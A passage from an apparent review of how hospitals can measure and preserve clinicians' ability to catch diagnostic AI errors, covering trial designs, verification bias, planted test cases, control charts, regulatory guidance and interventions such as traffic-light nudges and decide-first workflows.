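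The length of the gap still varies widely. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a gap of at least a month as common. Two more studies, neither about AI, used gaps of one week (*The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*) and more than six months (*Bringing light to the reading room*).

Readers may keep habits from the first session even after a gap long enough for them to forget the images. Researchers often also have half of the readers start with the tool and half without it. This cancels out any advantage of the second session if that advantage is the same in both orders, but it may not be. Suppose readers are right in 80% of cases alone and 86% with the tool, and those who start with the tool learn something that raises their later unaided accuracy to 82%. The average unaided accuracy is then 81%, so the measured gain is 5 points instead of 6.

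A longer washout would reduce this error, although Nuutinen and Leskelä warn that readers' diagnostic standards may change during a long gap. For measuring long-term use, however, a washout is unsuitable because it is meant to remove the effects of earlier exposure that researchers want to study. Nuutinen and Leskelä also suggest limiting a test to about 30 minutes so that fatigue doesn't distort the answers, but fatigue is part of what a hospital needs to measure.

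### Costs and limits of the double wedge

The double wedge needs many clinicians. Of the 100 clinicians in the example, 80 contribute to the estimate of the global effect in period 2, 58 in period 3 and 33 in period 4. A hospital that only wants the total effect should randomise clinicians to always or never have the tool, a design that uses all 100 in every period.

In a small trial, randomising cases can also estimate the total effect more accurately than the double wedge, even though the estimate is biased, because chance differences between clinicians matter less. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs to find how many clinicians the double wedge needs before its typical error, from bias and chance together, is smaller than the error from randomising cases.

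| Carryover | Growing deference | Learning which advice to trust | Alert fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 3,678 | About 1,247 | More than they simulated |
| 0.1 | About 833 | About 260 | More than they simulated |
| 0.2 | About 175 | Any number they simulated | About 5,827 |

The median trial in their review had 89 participants. A trial of that size would usually estimate the total effect better by randomising cases, unless clinicians changed their habits a great deal. Collecting many cases from each clinician in every period should lower these thresholds, since the simulated clinicians decided only one case per period. But randomising cases gives no straightforward way to estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects, so a hospital that wants to estimate them needs the larger trial.

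Even a trial with 100 clinicians can measure skill only roughly. Suppose each clinician decides 50 cases per period and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The estimated skilling effect in period 3, which compares 9 clinicians with 33, would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The trial could detect a very large drop in accuracy but not a 3-point loss. Combining several periods and recruiting from several hospitals would both reduce the margin of error.

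Contact between colleagues can also bias the comparison. A doctor with the tool may tell a doctor without it what she has learned, or complain about it and discourage a future user. According to the protocol for the family-doctor trial, a patient may also see a doctor from one group and later a doctor from the other. Clinicians may compete for resources too. If an alert leads the doctors who have it to fill the intensive care beds, other doctors' patients do worse, and the tool looks better than it is. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites to schedules in such cases. Eight schedules require at least eight hospitals, and realistically many more, because with only one hospital per schedule, an unusual hospital could determine its schedule's result.

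The software has to follow each clinician's schedule automatically, by linking it to her user account and tracking her place in it. Some clinicians will also have to give up a tool they like, so researchers should probably get their agreement before the trial starts.

Finally, Wang and Baiocchi assume that the tool stays the same throughout. If the vendor updates it halfway, comparisons within a period are still fair, because everyone who has the tool gets the new version. But long-term users bring habits from the old version, so the habituation effect no longer describes long use of a single tool. It might instead usefully show whether old habits are dangerous with new software.

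Language models are harder to fit into the design. They produce free text instead of one recommended decision, the text depends on what the clinician types, and some systems adapt to their user over time. Long-term users may get different advice than first-time users about the same patient, because they have learned to ask better questions or because the software has adjusted to them. The difference between the two groups would then combine changes in the clinician with changes in the tool. Researchers could turn off the adaptation during the trial and show both groups the same prepared text for some cases, but the results would then say less about how clinicians use the system in practice.

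## Monitoring clinicians and tool together in routine care

A hospital may keep using a tool for years after a trial ends, with new staff, new patients and new software versions. To know whether its clinicians still catch the tool's errors, it has to keep recording what the tool and the clinician each concluded, find out which was right, and calculate how often clinicians catch the tool's errors and how often they reject correct advice. It also needs to act when either rate changes.

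Most current monitoring is much simpler. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the US with experience of AI or an interest in it. The most common method was to manually compare the AI's results with the radiology reports afterwards. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

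### What to record

Long-term monitoring needs the same basic records as a study of a working session. The log also has to include cases in which the tool raised no alarm, because omission errors happen in those cases. It should store the tool's settings as well as its version number, since changing the alert threshold changes which errors clinicians see. For a language model, the hospital has to keep what the clinician typed and the model's exact draft, because the same request may produce different text the next day.

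Hospitals don't always keep these records. A contributor to the imaging website The ICE Community recalls writing a data retention guideline for a group of 19 hospitals. The contributor advised them to show radiologists the boxes that detection software draws on mammograms, but to delete the boxes from permanent storage. If a radiologist misses a cancer, nobody can tell later whether she followed the software or overrode it. In other cases the vendor has the logs, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to buy a tool only if the contract gives the hospital access to them.

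Asking clinicians to report the AI's errors works poorly. Chow and colleagues found that radiologists often don't do so consistently, because it adds to their work. It is better to have software extract the clinician's decision from something she already produces, such as the diagnosis in her signed report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also suggests watching for clusters of overrides and changes in how long clinicians spend on the AI's output. It recommends weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after an incident or a software update.

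### Errors that nobody rechecks

The right answer can come from follow-up, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis, or from a blinded second reading by an expert who sees neither the AI's output nor the first decision. Both take time, so hospitals may be tempted to recheck only the cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed. Such selective checking causes verification bias, a distortion that arises when the chance of checking a case depends on its result.

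Suppose a department reads 10,000 scans with a tool that is wrong on 200 of them.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows the AI | 9,702 | 80 |
| Clinician overrides the AI | 98 | 120 |

The true catch rate is 60%. But if the hospital rechecks only the 218 disagreements, it finds 120 AI errors, all of which clinicians caught, so the catch rate appears to be 100%. The 80 shared errors stay hidden until some of those patients come back with a disease that nobody reported.

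Treating the clinician's report as the correct answer creates a similar problem. In this example, the tool's output matches the report in 97.8% of cases, close to its true accuracy of 98%. If the clinicians stopped checking and signed whatever the tool produced, the match would rise to 100%, and the tool would seem to have improved.

To find shared errors, the hospital has to reread a random sample of the cases in which everyone agreed. If it rereads 1,000 of the 9,782 agreements, it should find about 8 shared errors, which suggests about 80 in total. With so few errors, the estimated catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 77%. Rereading 4,000 narrows the range to roughly 54% to 67%. The hospital can narrow the range further without rereading more cases by sampling borderline cases more heavily, as long as it records each case's chance of selection and weights the results to match.

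Amoei and colleagues would have human reviewers check cases with warning signs, such as unusual symptoms or unsupported citations in the AI's text, instead of a fixed share of all cases. Reviewers should then find more errors per hour of work. But checking only those cases can't show how many errors clinicians and the tool have in common in cases that look ordinary, so they would also recalculate error counts on samples from practice.

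Even a blinded second reader will miss some of the errors that the clinician and the tool share. Amoei and colleagues cite research showing that the breast lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI, and a second radiologist will probably struggle with the same ones. Follow-up reveals some of these lesions, though perhaps years later. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*, a speaker named Mehrizi says the most dangerous situation is when the human and the AI look at the same thing and "drift together".

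### How many errors it takes

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% between two periods. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of AI errors needed in each period is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

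Here *a* is the first catch rate, *b* is the second and *m* is their average. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives (1.27 + 0.53)² ÷ 0.04, or about 81 errors per period. A radiologist who reads 50 cases a day with a tool that is wrong in 2% of them encounters about one error a day, so each period has to last about 81 working days, or roughly four months. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 293 errors per period.

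The better the tool, the longer this takes.

| AI outputs that are wrong | Working days per period | Cases with a known answer per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81 | 4,050 |
| 1% | 162 | 8,100 |
| 0.2% | 810 | 40,500 |

With the best of these tools, each period would have to last more than three years, and by then the hospital would probably have replaced the software. The last column may be an even bigger obstacle, because the hospital can't know which outputs were wrong until someone has established the right answers.

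Amoei and colleagues have the same difficulty with their own audit, which tests how often an unaided clinician and a model fail on the same case. In their example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. They suggest rejecting a model if the true rate is more than 1.2 times this. But even if the errors were independent, the model would clearly pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

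A hospital can collect errors faster by pooling its readers' results, since ten radiologists together meet 81 errors in about 8 working days. But pooled figures can hide large changes in individuals. If two of the ten fall from a catch rate of 80% to 40% and the others don't change, the average falls only to 72%, and a comparison with 81 errors per period would detect that drop about one time in five. The average can also fall because a careful reader has retired. A hospital should keep each reader's counts and add them up over a longer time, even if its monthly review covers only the pooled figure.

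### Planted threats at airports

Airports have the same problem in a more extreme form, since a screener may never see a real bomb. They use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the FAA introduced it in the hope of making screeners more diligent. The psychologist Broadbent had already discussed the idea in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors, according to Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*.

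The software adds a fictional threat to 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the software immediately shows her whether the item was fictional. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without it.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to find how many a screener must see before her score is reliable, meaning that differences between screeners reflect ability more than luck. In the first half-year, 93 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. By the last half-year it took 189, because average detection had risen above 90% and the screeners had become hard to tell apart. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser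 and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 planted threats.

The scores also predicted how well screeners found real weapons. When the airport sent people through security with hidden weapons, screeners found 79% of the weapons that passed through the X-ray machines. A screener whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real weapon. However, screeners detected planted threats more often than real weapons, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

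The difficulty of the planted images matters as much as their number. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that seven months of data couldn't reliably distinguish between the performance of 333 cabin baggage screeners, probably because nearly all of them found the threats easy. With harder images, one month of data was enough to reach a reliability of 0.7 among 74 checked baggage screeners. Half of the images planted for the checked baggage screeners were harmless bags, so the researchers could also measure false alarms. A hospital should likewise include cases in which the AI is known to be right, so that it can measure how often clinicians reject correct advice.

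The results support planting as a method of measurement, but these screeners were looking for weapons without an AI's advice, so the results don't show how well anyone catches a machine's mistakes.

### Planting cases in a hospital

*Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* proposed adding fictional patients to radiologists' worklists. It also surveyed 1,503 members of the Association of University Radiologists, of whom 153 (10%) replied. Of these, 44% disagreed that fictional patients should be used to monitor performance in real time, 31% agreed and 25% were neutral. Because so few replied, these figures may not represent the profession.

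| Expected problem | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Time taken from clinical work | 89% |
| Confusion when phoning in an abnormal result | 84% |
| Fear of liability in court | 72% |
| Fear of disciplinary action | 67% |
| Constantly wondering which cases are real | 63% |
| Feeling upset or patronised | 58% |

To measure the catch rate, a hospital has to plant wrong AI outputs as well as diseases. It could take an old scan that the AI misread and put it on the worklist under a fictional name, along with the AI's original output. This puts no patient at risk, but it adds work. One planted case a day means 2% more reading for someone who reads 50 cases a day.

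Instead of inventing a patient, the hospital could show a false output on a real patient's scan, but the radiologist might follow the false advice. The software would have to reveal the error as soon as she signed, hold back the report, and make her read the scan again with the genuine output. Even then, the false output might still influence her, and in an emergency the delay alone could do harm. Fictional patients therefore seem the better choice for routine images. They are much harder to use on a ward, because a nurse who receives a sepsis alert will go and look for the patient.

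Kadem and Al-Khazraji, in *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, suggest testing clinicians with simulated patients outside live care. This would avoid these dangers, but clinicians would know they were being tested.

A hospital can probably get staff to consent if it tells them in advance that it will plant errors, without saying when. The airport screeners knew about the system. Agreeing on who sees the results would also help. In the radiology survey, 97% of respondents wanted the radiologist to receive her own results, but only 57% wanted a radiology supervisor to see them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and a hospital that did the same would probably lose its radiologists' cooperation.

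Clinicians may also recognise the planted cases. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of planted images unrealistic. Computer-generated scans might have the same weakness, since radiologists correctly identified AI-generated images about 75% of the time in research covered by AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. Real archived scans avoid this problem, but clinicians could still recognise a test if the patient has no earlier scans and the referring doctor is unfamiliar. The hospital can check for this by comparing the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for genuine errors found by random rereading. If clinicians catch 85% of planted errors and 55% of equally difficult real ones, they are probably recognising the tests.

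The hardest problem is that planted errors change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If a tool is wrong in 0.2% of cases, a radiologist who reads 50 cases a day sees a real error every 10 days on average. Planting one error a day makes errors 11 times as common, and people tend to check more when a tool fails more often. The baggage-screening paper describes this as a benefit, because people often miss rare targets. But the extra alertness may last only while planted errors are frequent. A hospital that plants errors for one month a year could measure its radiologists when they are most alert and learn little about how they perform in the other eleven months.

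It could instead plant errors all year at a low rate, or vary the rate at random from month to month. If radiologists catch 80% of errors in months with one planted error a day but 65% in months with one a week, they probably catch less than 65% of the tool's own errors when none are planted.

Telling clinicians that an error was planted can have side effects too. Buser and colleagues warn that a baggage screener may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional threat. A radiologist who gets used to tests might dismiss a strange but correct AI finding as another test.

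### Reading a control chart

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that show how much it normally varies by chance. A result outside the limits prompts a search for the cause. Manufacturers developed these charts to monitor production, and Chow and colleagues describe a proposal to use them for medical AI.

Suppose five radiologists each receive one planted error per working day, or about 100 a month in total, and their usual catch rate is 80%. The limits are

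*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the usual catch rate and *n* is the number of errors in the month. This gives 80% ± 12 points, so the hospital investigates if the monthly rate falls below 68% or rises above 92%.

The limits are wide because the hospital checks the chart every month. If it ran an ordinary test at the 5% level each time, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing had changed. With these limits, the chance is about 3%. If the catch rate drops to 60%, the first month's result will fall below the limit more than nine times out of ten. But if it drops only to 75%, each month's result has about a 4% chance of falling below the limit. Many users of control charts therefore also investigate when eight results in a row are below the usual level, which detects slow drift but takes eight months.

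The rate at which clinicians wrongly reject the tool's advice needs its own chart. If it rises along with the rate of correct rejections, clinicians may be rejecting more advice of every kind, as happens with alert fatigue.

### Separating a change in the tool from a change in its users

If clinicians start catching a smaller share of the tool's real errors, the cause may be a software update that left only subtle errors, rather than a change in the clinicians. The hospital can check whether the tool has changed by running the current software on a fixed set of local cases with known answers. It can also plant errors of constant difficulty and compare how often clinicians catch them over time, to see whether their performance has changed.

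| What happened | AI accuracy on the fixed set | Catch rate, planted errors | Catch rate, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians check less | Same | Falls | Falls |
| Update removes obvious AI errors | Rises | Same | Falls |
| Update adds obvious AI errors | Falls | Same | May rise |
| New scanner causes subtle AI errors | Same | Same | Falls |

Several of these can happen at once. After an update, for example, clinicians may hear that the new version is better and check it less.

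Clauser's 2026 editorial on automation bias in mammography, which Hall quotes, recommends regularly testing the AI on a separate set of cases that represents each hospital's patients. A fixed set of old images would show the effect of updating the AI but not of updating the mammography machine, because all the images predate the machine's update, so the hospital also needs recent cases. A sensible routine would be to test each new AI version before clinicians use it, increase random rereading for the first few weeks, and start a new section of the control chart.

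Some warning signs appear before anyone knows whether the AI's outputs are correct. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, track whether the AI's inputs and outputs have changed since the hospital started using it. In their example, the outputs for one scanner's images crossed the alert threshold a week after a software update. The hospital paused the tool, partly reversed the update and fixed an error in how the software prepared the images. Four weeks after the update, the monitoring measurements were back to normal. This monitoring is quick and inexpensive, but it would not detect that clinicians had stopped checking a stable tool.

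In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should use formal statistical tests, with separate tests for changes in the data and declines in the AI's performance. The same approach would work for the rate at which clinicians catch the AI's errors, but hospitals would have to establish the correct answer in more cases.

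### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Guidance on monitoring AI after deployment is mostly about the software. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved in 2026, refers to clinicians most directly. It says that practices should track how each AI model performs and record its version. They "may also" monitor whether clinicians engage with the output and how often they override or modify it, to identify poorly performing models or people who need training. Monitoring clinicians is therefore optional, and counting overrides doesn't measure what share of the tool's errors a clinician catches. Clinicians A and B in the earlier example overrode the tool equally often, but A caught three times as many of its errors.

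The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that lets hospitals compare their tools' performance with national benchmarks. According to The ICE Community, the registry measures how well the AI's outputs match labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. It can therefore detect when a tool suddenly starts to disagree with radiologists, but not whether radiologists have begun accepting everything the tool reports. The Royal College of Radiologists runs a British registry that records where hospitals use AI, but Chow and colleagues reported in 2025 that it contains no performance data.

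In their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies call for monitoring an AI tool's accuracy after a hospital introduces it. They warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed, which is a good reason to analyse catch rates by shift and staffing level.

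In draft guidance from January 2025, the US FDA said that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had such a plan. In August 2025, the agency also issued final guidance on plans that let a manufacturer get advance approval for future changes to its AI (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). Faster updates may improve the tools, but they also give hospitals more versions to check.

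The FDA included human-AI interaction among six topics when it asked for public comments on measuring AI devices in real use, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. The agency's priorities for 2026 included new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance, but these were "yet to come", according to Scott in *AI as health care*. An international draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026), has separate sections on human oversight and real-world performance evaluation. The EU's AI Act requires monitoring after sale and traceable records, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes.

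AuntMinnie reports that Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, in another 2026 editorial, called for evaluating complete diagnostic systems, not just algorithms. A registry like Assess-AI would be a natural place to start. The American College of Radiology's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026) says that the registry already collects AI results and information from radiologists' reports for a dozen uses, including detecting brain haemorrhages and pulmonary embolism. If participating hospitals also sent in blinded rereadings of a random sample of cases, the registry could pool enough AI errors to estimate how often radiologists catch them, which no single hospital could measure alone.

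## Changes to the work meant to keep clinicians effective

If monitoring shows that clinicians miss too many of a tool's errors, a hospital can change how the tool presents its advice, who decides first, or what clinicians learn about their own record. It can also make them work without the tool from time to time. (Rest breaks mainly address tiredness within a session, and holding clinicians accountable raises legal questions of its own.)

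### Warning lights on doubtful advice

After their ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning could make physicians more careful with wrong answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group also saw a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

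Three language models from different families rated their confidence in the recommendation. Under the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered before the trial, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over cases with right and wrong advice. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, the gain on the three cases with wrong advice was about 15 points. If it also made physicians distrust right advice and lose 4 points on those cases, the gain on the cases with wrong advice was about 19 points. The 4-point loss would then far outweigh the 19-point gain in routine work, where perhaps 99% of the advice is right.

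The traffic light also gave physicians the opinion of three other models, which the control group didn't have. These physicians may have scored higher because they thought harder or because they avoided whatever was marked red. A third group with randomly coloured lights would help separate these explanations.

The lights may also work less well on a model's own mistakes than on planted ones. Other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but they may make the same mistakes as the model they are checking, and so rate those mistakes highly. Suppose clinicians catch 50% of errors without lights, 80% of those marked red and 30% of those marked green. If the lights mark 80 of 100 errors red and the rest green, clinicians catch 70. If the lights mark only 40 red, clinicians catch 50, the same as without lights.

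### Withholding advice that is probably wrong

A more drastic remedy is selective prediction, in which the software hides outputs it flags as unreliable and leaves those decisions to the clinician. Developers usually evaluate this with simulations that assume clinicians who see no output decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025, revised 2026) with 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients for acute respiratory failure.

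Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or any combination of these. Each condition has its own treatment, so every case requires three separate decisions. Clinicians treated three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one condition. One group saw all of the AI's scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

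| Decisions where the AI was wrong | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the incorrect scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. For these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

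Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may take a missing score as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The remaining scores may also draw attention to the other conditions. If the screen shows that heart failure is likely and gives no score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and the clinician may not go on to consider pneumonia. An earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, in which the AI showed either everything or nothing, found that withholding advice did reduce the harm from wrong advice. Hiding all three scores whenever one is doubtful might therefore work better, although clinicians would also lose some correct advice.

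Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but by only 2 among those who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what a missing score means. But the experienced group also included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

The cases without AI always came first, so some of the rise in missed treatments could be due to clinicians getting tired or hurrying. A group that did all nine cases without AI would have shown whether it was. The comparison between showing and withholding wrong scores is sounder, because clinicians were assigned to those groups at random.

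Software in clinical use would be worse at choosing which scores to hide. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong score, and only about 11% of the scores they withheld were right. A tool in clinical use has to rely on estimated uncertainty instead. For example, it might make 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and hide the 150 with the highest estimated uncertainty. If 60 of those are wrong, it has also hidden 90 correct predictions. The other 40 errors remain among the 850 visible predictions, so the visible error rate falls from 10% to under 5%, and clinicians may then check the predictions they see even less.

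### Who decides first

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of combining clinicians with an AI. In the usual one, the clinician sees the AI's advice along with the case. In another, the clinician records a decision before seeing the advice and can then revise it.

In the third arrangement, which they call displacement, no clinician sees the AI's advice, so none can defer to it. Software accepts the first clinician's answer if it matches the AI's. If the two differ, a second clinician, who knows neither answer, reads the case and decides.

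The data came from four studies with 330 participants in total.

| Accuracy | Knee MRI | Heart tracings (ECG) | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI first | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Clinician first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displaced | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement did best in three specialties, although its lead over deciding first was not significant for the X-rays. If all errors are independent, its accuracy depends only on the accuracy of the clinicians, *H*, and of the AI, *A*:

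displaced accuracy = *H* × *A* + (1 − *H*) × *A* × *H* + *H* × (1 − *A*) × *H*

The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second clinician agrees with that one. For the MRI scans, the formula gives 87%, which matches the observed result. For the endoscopy videos, Cabitza and colleagues predicted 89% but observed 85%. The result was probably lower because some videos were hard for everyone. When the first clinician and the AI make the same mistake, no second clinician looks at the case.

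The formula also explains the poor result for heart tracings. Many participants in that study had little expertise, and a second reader who is right 54% of the time is barely better than chance at settling a disagreement. Participants did much better when they could see the advice of an AI that was right more often than they were.

Much of displacement's advantage comes from having a second clinician. If three radiologists who were each 76% accurate read every MRI scan independently and took a majority vote, they would be right about 85% of the time, close to the 87% for displacement. The AI mainly saves labour. It agreed with the first radiologist on 68% of the scans, so displacement needs about 1,320 readings per 1,000 scans, while the three-radiologist vote needs at least 2,000. A department where one radiologist now reads each scan would still need about a third more reading time.

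The researchers in these studies simulated displacement by combining answers that participants had already given, rather than testing it live. In a real department, a first reader who knows that software and a colleague can catch her mistakes might take less care, which would make the whole arrangement less accurate.

The MRI and ECG studies compared AI-first with clinician-first, and AI-first did better in both. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference in general diagnosis. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician went first, compared with 75% without AI. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of 10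 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Having physicians decide first had an unexpected drawback in this trial. They pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and those answers seem to have influenced its output even though it was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases where the physician went first, compared with 3% where the AI went first. An AI that repeats a physician's diagnoses is less likely to correct mistakes in them. Hospitals can avoid this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer.

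The results don't settle which order is safer, because all three comparisons measured overall accuracy. The study of veterinary radiologists found that people who decide first agree with the AI less often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose that a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and that clinicians who see its advice first reject 2% of its correct advice and catch 30% of its errors, while those who decide first reject 6% and catch 60%. Seeing the advice first then gives slightly higher accuracy (91.2% against 90.6%), but deciding first catches twice as many of the tool's errors. A hospital might reasonably prefer deciding first if the tool's errors are more dangerous than those clinicians make by rejecting correct advice, or if it fears that an update could make the tool's errors more common.

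Deciding first may also preserve skill, since the clinician keeps practising. Cabitza and colleagues expect it to leave clinicians less dependent on the AI than the usual arrangement does, but they did not measure this. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians took modestly longer when they went first, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI did. The difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

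### Telling clinicians how well they do

Clinicians who know how often they and the tool are right should, in theory, be better at deciding when to trust the tool over their own judgment. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first round, the radiologists diagnosed each of 75 cases, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. At least 30 days later, each received a page showing their accuracy alone and with the AI, the AI's accuracy, and how many of their changes of mind had been correct. They had to answer a question about these figures before reading another 100 cases, this time with the AI's answer in view from the start.

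On the fifty cases that appeared in both rounds, the radiologists were right 62.5% of the time alone, 65.7% with the AI in the first round and 64.7% with it after the feedback. The AI alone was right 70% of the time. The feedback therefore produced no measurable improvement, and the radiologists still rejected too much good advice. In the first round, they changed their minds in only a fifth of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

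The study changed two things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of feedback. Showing the AI's answer first would probably increase agreement even without feedback. The study also had only eight radiologists, so it could have missed a useful benefit.

The feedback had two weaknesses. First, it was imprecise. Across the group, the AI beat the radiologists by 6 points in the first round, but the margin of error for one radiologist's gap over 75 cases is about 12 points, so some of them may have received figures that were largely luck. Second, a radiologist can't tell from an average which advice to reject. If she learns that the AI is usually better than she is, she can follow it more often, but she will then also accept more of its errors. Feedback on individual cases, such as a scan where the AI missed a tumour and she agreed with it, would teach her more. It also takes more work, since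 someone has to establish the right answer for each case, but a hospital that already plants errors or rereads a random sample has those answers.

### Working without the tool

Regular sessions without the tool are meant to preserve the skill that clinicians need to catch its errors. In the colonoscopy studies in Yokohama and Poland, doctors alternated between working with and without AI, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. Neither study compared these doctors with colleagues who used the AI every day, so the studies offer only indirect evidence and cannot show whether the days without it helped.

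A direct test would randomly assign clinicians who use the tool either to keep using it every day or to work without it for, say, one day a week. After a year, both groups would take the same assessment without the tool. If the group with tool-free days did better, those days would have preserved some skill, and the hospital could use the size of the difference to judge whether they were worthwhile.

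Patients treated while the tool is off lose its benefit. If a polyp detector raises a doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 33%, switching it off one day in five lowers her average by 1 percentage point. For images, hospitals can avoid this problem by having clinicians practise on archived cases. They can also have clinicians decide first on a random fifth of real cases and then show them the AI's answer, which gives them practice without denying any patient the tool. This is harder with live video, where the doctor has to find the polyp before the camera moves on.

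Sessions without the tool also give the hospital a running record of how clinicians perform unaided. Otherwise, it would have no such record until the tool failed.

### Whether a remedy keeps working

All of these experiments tested clinicians who had just encountered the remedy for the first time. The nudge trial was planned as a single session of about 75 minutes, the survey on withheld scores took about 20 minutes, and the prostate study gave its feedback once, just before the second round. A prompt that works in the first few cases may stop working after clinicians have seen it many times.

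Traffic lights on AI advice seem especially likely to lose their effect. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice. In an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, 94% of red lights flag wrong advice. In a hospital where 1% is wrong, only 14% do. Clinicians would learn that most red lights are false alarms, as they do with other alerts. They would also learn that advice marked green is almost always right, and might stop checking it.

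Messages that the AI has withheld its advice could lose their effect in the same way, although experience might help if it teaches clinicians that a missing score does not mean a negative one. Feedback may need to be repeated constantly. At Penda Health, the clinicians who ignored the most alerts slipped back despite coaching.

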